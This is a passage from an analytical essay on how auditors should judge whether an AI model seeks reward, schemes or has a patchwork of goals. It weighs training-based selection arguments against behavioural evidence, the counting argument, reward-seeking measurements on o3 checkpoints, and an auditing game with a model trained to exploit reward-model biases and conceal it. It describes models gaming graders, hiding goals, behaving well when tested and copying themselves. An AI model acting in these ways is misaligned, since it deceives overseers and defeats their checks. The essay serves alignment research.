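Kuhn's own examples show that people can obtain results that contradict what their theories led them to expect. In the 1930s, scientists who bombarded uranium with neutrons expected to produce other heavy elements and chose their chemical tests accordingly. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann added barium to the solution to help collect the heavy element they were looking for, but then could not separate the radioactive product from the barium. They wrote in 1939 that as chemists they ought to call the product barium, but that as nuclear chemists they could not yet bring themselves to contradict all previous experience. The product was barium, formed when uranium atoms split. The expectation of heavy elements had delayed this finding for years, but a procedure based on that expectation also produced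 the evidence against it.

The ape research ended in a similar way. Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for other chimpanzees in the wild. But he recorded Nim's interactions with the trainers and counted the signs systematically, which allowed him to discover, contrary to his hopes, that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim.

Theory-laden evidence can therefore still test a theory fairly, as long as some possible results would count against the theory. Auditors looking for scheming can compare how often the model cuts corners when monitoring appears to be on or off. They need the idea of scheming to think of this comparison, but the idea does not guarantee that the two rates will differ. Strict separation allows this much dependence on theory, since it excludes only theories about what training selects. But its defenders cannot assume that the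 evidence is free of those theories just because the report omits them.

One remedy is to use blinded graders, who would not know which model produced a transcript, which goal the auditors suspected or whether the monitoring had appeared to be on. They could first record what happened in plain terms, for example that the model skipped the tests and said the program was ready, and leave somebody else to judge the motive. Mixing in transcripts from models with known goals would show how often a grader gives false alarms. If the grader is a language model, the auditors can easily run it again on the same transcripts with different instructions. If it flags 30 of 100 transcripts when told to look for scheming and 12 when told to look for careless work, the auditors should report both numbers.

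Blinding does not correct for a leading scenario or a misleading label on an internal component. The scenario needs a control like the one with the desserts, and steering can help test the label. If strengthening the "deception" component makes the model talk about cameras but does not make it lie, the label was wrong.

Auditors can also ask people who favour different hypotheses to describe the same transcript, then look for a further test for which their descriptions predict different results. This works less well if the rivals share a mistake. Aufrecht reports an example from the philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik, who examined theories about why people differ in spatial ability. The proposed causes included hormones before birth and the way the brain divides tasks between its two halves, but all the theories rested on the assumptions that men have more of the ability and that the cause is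 biological. Testing the theories against one another could not expose either assumption. Auditors who debate whether a model is a "schemer" or a "fitness-seeker" similarly take for granted that it has some goal it pursues across many settings. At least one of the rival descriptions should therefore do without such a goal, for example by attributing the behaviour to misread instructions.

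## Hoyningen-Huene's separation of several distinctions

Kuhn's critics accused him of rejecting the distinction between discovery and justification, but they did not all have the same distinction in mind. Hoyningen-Huene (2006), in *Context of discovery versus context of justification and Thomas Kuhn*, recalls that many philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s decided that Kuhn had failed to understand the distinction and was too uneducated in philosophy to take seriously. In a 1987 paper, Hoyningen-Huene had catalogued several distinctions that philosophers were discussing under the one name. An auditor who appeals to "the context distinction" to support strict separation therefore has to say which one they mean.

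### The catalogue

Aufrecht gives the headings of the 1987 catalogue, which come to roughly this:

- *Two stages in time*: scientists first discover a hypothesis and afterwards justify it.
- *Two kinds of process*: people in fact arrive at hypotheses in all sorts of ways, while justifying a hypothesis is a process that has to meet certain standards.
- *Empirical and logical study*: it takes observation to find out how a discovery happened, but logic can determine whether the evidence supports the result.
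- *Two groups of disciplines*: history, psychology and sociology deal with discovery, and philosophy deals with justification.
- *Two types of question*: asking how a claim arose differs from asking whether it holds.
- *External and internal factors*: influences on scientists from outside their subject differ from the evidence and arguments within it.
- *Two perspectives*: one can describe science or evaluate it.

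Someone can accept some of these distinctions and reject others. Ammon, in *Knowledge, the context distinction and its impact*, finds an early form of the second in a 1928 book by Carnap, who wrote that emotions, drives and living conditions may direct a scientist's interests, but that nobody may appeal to intuition or emotional needs when justifying a thesis. This does not imply that discovery and justification are successive stages, since a scientist may alternate between guessing and checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that philosophers who contrast conceiving a theory with assessing it do not usually assume that scientists finish the first before they start the second.

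The version of the distinction about disciplines had the largest practical effect. According to Ammon, it gave philosophers of science their own subject matter and a reason to ignore neighbouring fields, and historians and sociologists largely ignored the philosophers in return. But who should study something is a separate question from what counts as evidence. A historian who shows that a laboratory's scales were faulty gives everyone, including philosophers, a reason to doubt the result.

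### The lean version

Hoyningen-Huene found much to criticise in the catalogue, but he thought it had a core that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody in the debate had attacked. This *lean* version keeps only the two perspectives. The descriptive perspective covers what happened, including what people claimed at the time. The normative perspective covers whether a claim is true, reproducible, plausible or acceptable to other investigators, judged by epistemic norms rather than moral or aesthetic ones.

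Sturm and Gigerenzer (2006), in *How can we use the distinction between discovery and justification?*, express the lean version as two questions about any claim *p*: "How did someone come to accept that *p*?" and "Is *p* justified?" If *p* is the claim that the coding model aims to pass tests, the colleague's remark at lunch helps answer the first question but not the second.

The lean version has wide appeal because accepting it commits one to so little. One need not hold that discovery comes before justification, that discovery is irrational or that either belongs to a particular academic discipline. The lean version also leaves open which facts are relevant to the second question. Aufrecht explains that Hoyningen-Huene expected philosophers to agree on the two perspectives first and then debate whether they need historical information to evaluate a discovery. Dupuis-Mc Donald (2017), in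 *La distinction du contexte de découverte et du contexte de justification*, reads the lean version as an invitation to cooperate by first describing the methods, instruments and norms that led to a discovery and then evaluating them.

Strict separation is a rule about two documents, the search plan and the final report. The descriptive and evaluative perspectives do not correspond to these two documents, because one can describe or evaluate either.

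| | Describing | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|
| Search plan | Who proposed testing for scheming, and why? | Was this a good use of the auditors' two weeks? |
| Final report | How did the auditors come to agree on their verdict? | Do their reasons support it? |

An auditor who accepts the lean version agrees to keep the two columns apart. Strict separation is a further claim about what may pass from the first row to the second, and it needs its own argument.

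### What Kuhn rejected

Hoyningen-Huene (2025), in *Pablo Melogno and Thomas Kuhn*, calls the passage on the distinction in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* "absolutely enigmatic". Although he had been a visiting scholar with Kuhn at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he says he left the passage out of both his 1987 paper and his 1993 book on Kuhn because he did not understand it. He first attempted an interpretation in 2006.

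*The good old discovery-justification distinction* (García and Ilcic, 2024) summarises that interpretation, in which Kuhn was attacking a theory with three parts. The theory holds that innovation divides into a phase of discovery and a phase of justification, that discovery has no structure for logic to examine, and that logical analysis is enough to understand justification. The first part is the version of the distinction about stages in time, and the other two make up most of the version that opposes empirical to logical study. Aufrecht reports Hoyningen-Huene's conclusion that Kuhn challenged the opposition between the empirical and the logical but not the distinction's core. If scientists need values as well as logic to choose a theory, as Kuhn argued, then logical analysis is not enough to understand justification. But whether they chose well is still a different question from how they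 chose.

More recently, Hoyningen-Huene has endorsed the philosopher Pablo Melogno's blunter conclusion that Kuhn found the distinction unacceptable because it does not fit the results of historical research. Melogno was writing about Kuhn's 1984 lectures, which contain Kuhn's longest discussion of the subject. The two conclusions are compatible if Melogno's "distinction" means the whole theory, including its claims about phases and logic. Historical research could show that scientists do not work in two phases, but it could hardly show that describing a decision is the same as evaluating it, because the lean version of the distinction makes no prediction about what scientists do.

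García and Ilcic point out that the theory also has weaker forms, in which discovery may have a structure and justification may involve more than logic. These suit auditors better than the original because an auditor can search methodically through a list of possible goals, and needs judgement as well as logic to interpret ambiguous transcripts.

### Aufrecht's objection

Aufrecht doubts that the lean version is the core of all the others, because it does not match Reichenbach's version, which gave the two contexts their names. If she is right that Reichenbach's context of justification contains only the reconstructed argument and leaves the critic outside, then it is mostly description. As she puts it, justification happens *on* the context of justification, not within it.

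Reichenbach's advisory task has no clear place in the lean version of the distinction, because a philosopher who recommends a unit of measurement is neither describing what happened nor applying epistemic norms.

The objection is persuasive as history, but it has little force against using the lean version today, because a distinction can be sound even if the person who coined its vocabulary was drawing a different one. Aufrecht thinks the lean version can be useful and that Reichenbach might well have accepted it. She objects only that later readers have projected it onto his text.

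The mismatch has one practical consequence. Suppose the auditors of the coding model reach a verdict of reward-seeking partly because they know about the faulty tests in its training, but leave this out of their report. A reviewer who followed Reichenbach would have to put the selection argument back in, since a faithful reconstruction keeps the steps the auditors actually relied on. The argument would then belong to the context of justification even if it was worthless. A reviewer who followed the lean version would simply ask whether the argument was good, so neither reviewer could dismiss it as merely a matter of discovery.

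### The versions applied to an audit

Aufrecht recommends judging each version of the distinction as a tool, by whether it serves a given aim. A strict separatist wants to keep selection arguments out of the verdict, and most of the versions are poorly suited to that.

The version about stages in time would exclude anything the auditors thought of before they ran their tests. But if the developer is slow to hand over the training records, the auditors may not see them until the tests are finished. They would then think of the selection argument in the second stage, and the rule would allow it. If the records had arrived a week earlier, the rule would have excluded the same argument, even though the delay has nothing to do with the model's goals.

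The version of the distinction that separates two kinds of process would reasonably exclude hunches, hopes and fears. But a selection argument has steps that a critic can examine, so it belongs with the processes that have to meet standards.

The opposition between empirical and logical study does not justify excluding selection arguments either, though it looks more promising. Selection arguments rest on empirical claims about what reinforcement learning does to a network, and such claims might seem out of place if logic alone determined whether the evidence supports a verdict. But claims about how a schemer behaves are also empirical, and strict separation permits them. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but not that premises about transcripts are admissible and premises about training are not. Even if the opposition did justify the rule, it would be a poor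 foundation, because it is the version that Kuhn rejected on Hoyningen-Huene's reading.

One version of the distinction separates external from internal factors. In a remark quoted by García and Ilcic, Reichenbach described external features as those visible to an observer who "takes no notice" of the content of the knowledge. In an audit, these would include the release date, the auditors' fees and the current enthusiasm for research on scheming, none of which should affect the verdict. The number of faulty tests in the model's training is a different sort of fact because it concerns the model, not the auditors' circumstances.

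The version about disciplines comes closest to supporting a bar on selection arguments. A hospital might ask a radiologist to describe an X-ray without seeing the patient's notes, so that they do not influence the description. A developer could have one team study the training and another examine the finished model, and tell the second team to leave the training out of its report. This would sensibly bar selection arguments from that team's report. But somebody still has to combine the two reports to decide whether the model seeks reward, just as the treating doctor has to combine the X-ray with the notes, and the division of labour gives that person no reason to disregard the report on training.

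The two remaining distinctions, between types of question and between perspectives, are nearly the same once Sturm and Gigerenzer phrase the lean version as questions. The lean version excludes from the verdict the story of how the auditors came to believe it. It also excludes selection arguments, but only if they are part of that story.

### Two meanings of "origin"

Hoyningen-Huene was not writing about AI systems, so applying his distinction to them goes beyond his own claims. The application depends on an ambiguity in the word "origin". The context of discovery concerns the origin of a hypothesis, here how the auditor came to think that the model seeks reward, while a selection argument concerns the origin of the goal itself, or how the model came to seek reward, if it does.

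The standard examples in the philosophy of science make this ambiguity easy to miss. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream. Every benzene molecule has that structure however it was made, so the only origin worth discussing is that of Kekulé's idea. Likewise, scholars can study the history of Newton's thinking, but there are no records of how the law of gravitation itself came about. A language model has training records, so investigators can study how the model was formed as well as how an auditor arrived at a hypothesis about its goals.

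When a claim is about something with a history of its own, Sturm and Gigerenzer's two questions need a third beside them:

1. How did the auditor come to accept that the model seeks reward?
2. Is it justified to say that the model seeks reward?
3. How would the model have come to seek reward?

An answer to the third question can be part of an answer to the second. The claim that a model has a goal is more credible if its training contained something that tends to produce that goal, and less credible if it did not. The lean version separates the first question from the second but does not cover the third, so it cannot by itself exclude a selection argument from the verdict.

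As a strict separatist might point out, the selection argument is part of the answer to the first question because it led the auditor to think of reward-seeking. But it can also be part of the answer to the second, just as Salmon thought that one item could belong to both contexts.

### A dream and a journey

Goal audits resemble medicine more than physics or chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives diagnosis as an example of choosing among known hypotheses rather than thinking of a new one. An auditor deciding whether a model is a fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge is usually making the same kind of choice.

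Imagine two doctors who each see a patient with a fever and suspect malaria. The first suspects it because of a dream about mosquitoes. The second has read in the notes that the patient recently spent a month in a region where malaria is common.

Siegel defended Reichenbach's distinction by arguing that arriving at a claim while dreaming or hallucinating doesn't affect its credibility, as Dupuis-Mc Donald reports. For example, the first doctor's dream would have been just as likely if the patient had influenza, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds on malaria unchanged. But if 60% of the hospital's malaria patients had recently visited the region, compared with 3% of its other patients with fevers, the journey makes the odds on malaria 20 times as high.

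Both the dream and the journey belong in an account of how a doctor came to suspect malaria, but only the journey helps to justify the diagnosis, because it is part of the patient's history rather than the doctor's. If the first doctor later reads in the notes that this patient has also been to the region, the journey supports the diagnosis as strongly as if it had prompted the suspicion. If the second doctor learns that the notes belong to another patient, the journey no longer supports the diagnosis, although the account of how the suspicion arose is still true.

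The same thing can happen in an audit. An auditor might suspect reward-seeking after reading that many of the coding model's tests were faulty, then learn that the developers had corrected them before this model's training began. This finding doesn't change why the auditor first had the idea, but it removes the main premise of the selection argument. The argument is therefore more than a fact about how the auditor came to the idea, because new information about the training could not weaken such a fact.

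Siegel's account can accommodate this. According to Dupuis-Mc Donald, Siegel held that whatever helps to justify an idea does so regardless of any part it played in producing the idea. On this principle, the journey helps to justify the diagnosis whether or not it made the doctor think of malaria. Siegel also drew the broader conclusion that information relevant to generating an idea is not relevant to evaluating it. The second doctor is a counterexample to that conclusion, taken literally, because the journey is relevant to both.

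Facts about the investigator can sometimes be evidence too. If an experienced doctor's bad feelings about patients have usually turned out to be right, a colleague should take them seriously even before the doctor can explain them. An auditor's hunches could deserve the same treatment, though few auditors have yet seen enough confirmed cases to have a track record. So the contrast between the two meanings of "origin" is not a perfect test of relevance. It shows only that an argument about the model's past is not irrelevant just because it is about an origin.

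A model's training can be evidence about its goal even though the definition from Marks and colleagues does not mention training. On that definition, a goal consists in how a model would behave across many settings, so a model could be reward-seeking whatever its training had been. Some medical diagnoses do refer to the past. Silicosis, for instance, is by definition a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust, so a doctor cannot diagnose it without a view about what the patient inhaled. Reward-seeking is more like malaria, which a patient has if the parasites are present, wherever they came from. Travel to a region where malaria is common is still evidence for the diagnosis, because it makes the parasites more likely to be present.

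The doctors could have other reasons for leaving the journey out of the diagnosis. The hospital's travel notes might be too unreliable to be worth reading, or doctors who read them first might start to see parasites on slides that have none. A strict separatist needs to show a similar problem with selection arguments.

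## How much selection arguments show about a particular model

If a hospital's notes on patients' travel are usually wrong, doctors have good reason to leave them out of a diagnosis. Whether auditors have the same reason to leave out selection arguments depends on how reliable those arguments are and whether auditors can use them to distinguish the goals they most need to tell apart.

### How the forecast works

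*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a network as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations inside the network that affect its actions. In a cleaning robot, one pattern might make the robot reach for any rubbish in the middle of its view. A pattern's *influence* is how far the model's actions depend on it. In principle, researchers could measure this by disabling the pattern and comparing what the model does with and without it:

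*influence in a situation = KL(action probabilities without the pattern ‖ action probabilities with it)*

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so it is 0 if disabling the pattern changes nothing. The essay uses the formula only as an illustration, because switching off part of a network may not remove anything meaningful. A pattern counts as a motivation for X if it favours whatever actions the model expects to lead to X.

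To forecast which motivations will gain influence, one draws a graph of causes and effects. In the essay's example, a coding model earns reward for each test its program passes and for the score that a second network, called a reward model, gives the work. The main chain of causes is

*actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-term power*

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges have goals at different points on this chain. A fitness-seeker's goal is reward or influence, or something just before them. A schemer's goal comes after long-term power, and a kludge has several goals that lie further back than reward. In training, a competent model of any of these kinds does whatever earns the most reward, because reward is its goal, leads to its goal or follows from it. The essay calls all three *maximally fit*, using "fit" as in biology: a motivation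 is fit to the extent that its effects help it persist.

The motivation the developers intended is less fit if the reward is flawed, for example because some of the tests are faulty. How much this matters depends on what *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) calls *slack*, the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Training with little slack is like a financial firm that sacks anyone whose profits fall behind, while training with a lot of slack is like a firm where people have to bring in some profit only sometimes. The intended motivation could easily survive training with a lot of slack.

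The forecast also depends on what the model can do. Suppose a model wants the reward recorded in the log files to be high. If its best method is to pass the tests, training will strengthen this motivation. If it can edit the log files without changing the reward that the training algorithm uses, the edits will not strengthen the motivation. An auditor who misjudges the model's abilities will therefore make the wrong forecast even if the graph is correct.

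Schemers may not be quite maximally fit either. A schemer might sacrifice influence to copy itself to another computer, or it might mistake a trap for a real chance to seize power and lose its influence when the developers retrain it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which extends the model, therefore says that all three kinds are only approximately as fit as possible, and concludes that other properties must determine which of them, if any, training produces.

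### The implicit priors

The essay calls these other properties *implicit priors*, a catch-all for whatever makes one motivation more likely than another, apart from selection on behaviour. They are features of networks and training, so they differ from an auditor's own prior probability, though an auditor may use them to estimate it.

Pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text, is the best supported of them. Current models still behave much as they did after it, and many probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. This favors the intended motivation, which the model may have learned about from human writing and the developers' documents. The effect should weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning.

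Simplicity favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because a single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer of the network's parameters than a separate motivation for every situation. Training also strengthens a general goal more often. When a model meets an unfamiliar task, a kludge may contain no suitable motivation, while a desire for reward still applies and is strengthened again. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a kludge with one motivation for each kind could do just as well.

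Speed, by contrast, counts against schemers. A schemer has to work out that earning reward now will serve its later goal, and a fitness-seeker can skip this step. A kludge can skip even more, because a habit needs no reasoning about reward. Redwood Research adds that a schemer's circuitry for recognising when *not* to seek reward might never operate during training. If so, that circuitry could degrade, turning the schemer into a fitness-seeker.

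Finally, the counting argument is that there are many more possible long-term goals than forms of fitness-seeking, and almost any such goal could make a model scheme.

The essay does not say how much weight each consideration deserves, and without weights nobody can combine them. Simplicity and speed rank kludges and fitness-seekers in opposite orders, as counting and speed do for schemers and fitness-seekers. An auditor who cites only the consideration that supports a favourite hypothesis can therefore make any of the three look like the expected result.

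### Goals that earn the same reward

An equation from evolutionary biology shows why selection leaves this gap. George Price's equation divides the change in a population's average trait into two terms:

*change in average trait = Cov(trait, relative fitness) + transmission*

The first term is the covariance between the trait and fitness, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second measures how the trait changes between parent and offspring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. Here the population is the set of answers a model might give, and an answer's fitness is how much training raises its probability.

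To test this, the researchers trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tracked three components that a sparse autoencoder had found in its activations. At the start, one component was more active in correct answers, another was more active in wrong ones, and the third had no particular relation to correctness. In one version, they held each answer's trait score fixed so that only selection could change the average. Over 20 training steps, a component's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which its average moved. The size and course of the change varied between components, partly because the correlations may shift during training.

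We can apply the equation to two goals in the coding model. Suppose every program the model writes comes from either a desire for reward (trait value 1) or a scheme (trait value 0). If both motives earn the same reward on average, the covariance between trait and reward is 0, so selection doesn't change the balance between the motives. Any change has to come through the transmission term, for example if an update to the network changes the motive behind a program but not the program itself. The implicit priors are guesses about the starting balance and about changes of this kind.

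In a made-up example of what an auditor can still learn, two auditors assign each goal a probability before considering which goals the reward favours. Both then accept that selection multiplies the probability of each of the three maximally fit goals, relative to the intended goal, by 12.

| Goal | First auditor, before | First auditor, after | Second auditor, before | Second auditor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
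| Intended | 60% | 11% | 60% | 11% |
| Kludge | 25% | 56% | 10% | 22% |
| Fitness-seeker | 10% | 22% | 10% | 22% |
| Scheming | 5% | 11% | 20% | 44% |

The selection argument raised the auditors' estimate that the model has one of the unintended goals from 40% to 89%, so they agree that it probably does. But they still disagree fourfold about how likely scheming is, as they did at the start. A stronger selection argument would not narrow that gap. If selection had favoured the three goals by a factor of 1,000, the first auditor would still think a fitness-seeker twice as likely as a schemer, and the second would still think it half as likely.

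There are similar ties among fitness-seekers. Redwood Research distinguishes a model that wants reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward, from one that cares only about the *return* on its current action. The return is the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later ones usually discounted by a factor γ:

*Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …*

Developers of language models often give a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals the reward for the episode, and the two models behave identically. They might later differ in a way that matters, because taking power is much harder through a single action than through a long series of actions.

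### The counting argument and its critics

In his 2023 report, Carlsmith estimates how likely ordinary training methods are to produce schemers. He puts the probability at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. He bases a good part of that estimate on the counting argument.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model with the intended goal must aim for gold coins, and a reward-seeker must aim for reward. A schemer could aim for paperclips, staples, happiness or nearly anything else, as long as the goal extends far enough into the future and doing well in training is a good way to achieve it. More schemers than non-schemers therefore perform well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

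Carlsmith calls this last inference the *strict* counting argument and does not accept it. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, he points out, but factories still build cars because they do not arrange the parts at random. He also considers a case with 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. This is reassuring only if something in training pushes against scheming. When the goals earn equal reward, that push would have to come from something like the extra reasoning a schemer must do, a disadvantage that Carlsmith suspects outweighs any advantage in simplicity.

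Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the counting argument in 2024 with a parody. The vast majority of functions that fit a network's training data go wrong on new data, so the same reasoning predicts that trained networks will fail on new data. They usually do well, so Belrose and Pope concluded that there must be something wrong with reasoning by counting.

One reply is that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of a network's parameters. Many different settings can produce the same function, and Carlsmith cites research suggesting that simple functions take up more of the space of possible settings. The functions that work on new data could then be few in number and still fill most of the space. This answers the parody, but it also undercuts the counting argument's original conclusion, because a list of goals such as paperclips, staples and happiness then establishes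 nothing without an estimate of how much of the space schemers fill. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objected on these grounds that counting arguments are invalid unless they discuss which networks training favours to begin with.

A second reply is that the success of networks on new data is not evidence against schemers. A schemer would also do well on new problems that resembled its training, because it would have strong reason to. The parody shows that counting is an unreliable method, but not whether schemers are common.

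Carlsmith's own position falls between these. In his comparison, nobody knows whether Bob prefers Mexican or Chinese food, but his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. It would be rash to put the odds at ten to one that he ate Chinese food, because he may simply like Mexican food better, but the number of restaurants still has some relevance. Carlsmith calls his version the *hazy* counting argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so without a good account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and informal. It is a reasonable basis for looking for schemers, but an auditor could hardly use it to choose between 5% and 20% in the table.

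### Whether theory is any use here

Carlsmith asks whether arguments like these are worth having. He regards the likelihood of scheming as an empirical question and wants as much evidence as possible, but he expects evidence to be scarce. Researchers can build a model with a bad long-term goal, but that does not show how often such goals arise on their own. The best evidence would be catching a schemer that arose naturally, but schemers try not to be caught. Meanwhile, developers have to make decisions. If they reach roughly human-level models without having confirmed a natural case of scheming, whether they should trust a clean test result will depend partly on how good they think the theoretical arguments are.

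He also sympathises with people whose opinions these arguments hardly change, because the concepts are imprecise and may be misleading. Someone with either attitude can still use the arguments cautiously. More importantly for an audit, the 25% describes a kind of training and a kind of model. Auditors with two models that fit the description would have to start at 25% for both, and they couldn't use the argument to work out which one was the schemer.

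### From a kind of training to one model

Facts about the particular training run could narrow this down, but the behavioral selection model leaves many of them out. Its causal graph represents a typical training episode and ignores the order of events. But a model might try a cheat early, lose reward because the attempt was clumsy, and never try again, even though a subtler version would have earned reward. Another model from the same process might succeed the first time and come to rely on cheating. The essay concedes that its method will not help much if training depends heavily on such accidents.

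Also, reward can strengthen only what a model actually does. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which motivations reward can act on. The starting model matters for the same reason. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates what it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which reinforcement learning builds on tendencies that are already strong when it begins. Two companies could use identical rewards and produce models with different goals because they pretrained them on different text.

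Developers complicate the forecast further when they test a model, dislike what they find and change the training. This has two effects that the argument from reward alone leaves out. It selects against reward-seekers, which may reveal themselves by accepting a reward for something harmful, and it can select for schemers, which aim to be deployed and so have reason to behave well in the tests.

A model's goals may also keep changing after training. If copies of a model share a memory they can all read and write, ideas may spread through it because they are good at spreading, regardless of what reward favoured during training. A model that reflects on its own motivations might revise them, and some readers of the essay expect this to be one of the main influences on the goals of powerful systems. According to the essay, AI systems may also one day do most of the work of building their successors,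 and shape them so deliberately that a forecast based on reward would be useless.

Most of these gaps are larger for future systems than for the coding model. For a present-day audit, the main worries are the starting model, the order of training and the developers' corrections. Auditors with good access can learn something about each.

### Tests of the general tendency

Since Carlsmith wrote, researchers have begun to replace verbal arguments about selection with models they can test. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, asks when training will lead a model to reason explicitly about reward, given that it could also learn what to do in each environment without thinking about reward at all. Let *p* be the proportion of attempts in which the model reasons about reward. The core of the toy model resembles the replicator equation from biology, which, leaving out a constant, is

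*growth of p = p × (1 − p) × (skill with such reasoning − skill without it)*

If the model is equally skilled either way, *p* does not change, which is the tie again. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage of 0.2, growth is about 0.002 when *p* is 1% and 0.018 when it is 10%. So a tendency that starts out rare grows slowly, and it may never become common, because the model meanwhile gets better at the task by the direct route, which it practises far more often.

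The toy model then adds more environments. Practice in one carries over to others to some extent, and a habit of working out what the grader rewards may carry over better than a trick for one kind of problem. With enough different environments, reasoning about reward wins out even if its starting probability is very low. Each tenfold reduction in that probability multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor.

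This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it carries over at least as well as direct skill. The toy model also sorts every attempt into one of two classes and assumes that nothing learned by one route helps the other. Its author advises against taking the details seriously and proposes experiments on small language models to measure its quantities.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It reports tests of the framework on several training set-ups and models. The framework is meant to give people who disagree about training a common way to test the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject.

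Both pieces of work describe general tendencies, and neither shows that any given model seeks reward. The toy model gives an auditor some reason to assign a higher probability of reward-seeking to a model whose training was unusually varied. The newer framework could make selection arguments more specific if developers measured these pressures during the audited model's training run.

### Tests of particular models

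In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether actual models' behaviour depends on what the models believe their grader rewards. A capable model might disbelieve a statement of the grader's preference in the prompt, or recognise a test, so the researchers made two copies of each model and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

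They applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. Each copy was then given, about 300 times in each condition, a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
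|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives good evidence that later checkpoints were not just more easily led by documents. It tested harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided increasingly with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little.

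They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and found that its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat on tests. This suggests that the method detects what it is meant to, and that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more inclined to satisfy graders in other settings.

These are strong claims about particular models. For the o3 run, they also support the selection argument's central claim, that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking, because the comparison is between earlier and later versions of the same model. They are much weaker evidence of a general tendency, since one run could be unusual. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after its reinforcement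 learning, but did not find the effect. The difference might lie in the models, their training or how well they absorbed the documents, but an auditor who had assumed that Olmo 3 would change as o3 did would have been misled.

The test also does more than a selection argument can to separate goals that earn the same reward. A kludge may earn high reward without representing the grader, in which case its behaviour should not depend on beliefs about the grader. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a schemer could produce the same figures as a fitness-seeker. Some models also recognised the set-up as a test and sided with users because they expected graders to reward that.

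In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3 thought the right interpretation of its reasoning from the end of this kind of training was "we can't tell what it is". The researcher disagreed with the many people who had concluded, when they first read that reasoning, that o3's only goal was reward on the current episode, which they found less worrying than scheming.

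## Whether audit evidence can settle the verdict alone

If audit evidence is strong enough to far outweigh the prior, auditors lose little by leaving selection arguments out of a verdict. Researchers have tried to find out how strong the evidence is by running *blind auditing games*, in which the organisers train a model to have some goal or habit and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. In some of these games, auditors have found overwhelming evidence that a model has a bad goal. The games give much less support to a verdict that a model has no bad goal.

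### A model trained to please reward models

Marks and colleagues built their game around a known flaw in chatbot training. The reward models that score a chatbot's answers can be biased towards features that people do not value. A chatbot that set out to exploit those biases would be a fitness-seeker.

The researchers made up 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whole numbers written with a decimal point, and answers that ended by recommending a film. They trained a language model on invented documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. They held out the other five, which the model had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

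Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could examine the model and its training data found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the objective.

An auditor who notices chocolate in an unlikely recipe has found an oddity that could have many causes. Searching the training data for chocolate would turn up documents saying that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain it. These documents would explain the oddity and let the auditor predict dozens of others, then check those predictions against the model's behaviour.

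A strict separatist can accept all of this, because the auditor used the documents to find the hypothesis and the model's behaviour to confirm it. But without any mention of the documents, the report would be a list of quirks, with no explanation of why chocolate, decimal points and film recommendations belong together. The auditor could try to show that they serve one aim, using only the finished model, by describing a new bias in the prompt and seeing whether the model exploits it. That would be good evidence, but only someone who already had the hypothesis would think of the test.

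Even the white-box evidence in this game depended partly on the model's history, because the researchers had trained the sparse autoencoder partly on the invented documents. Good tools also did not guarantee success. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

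### What the open replication adds

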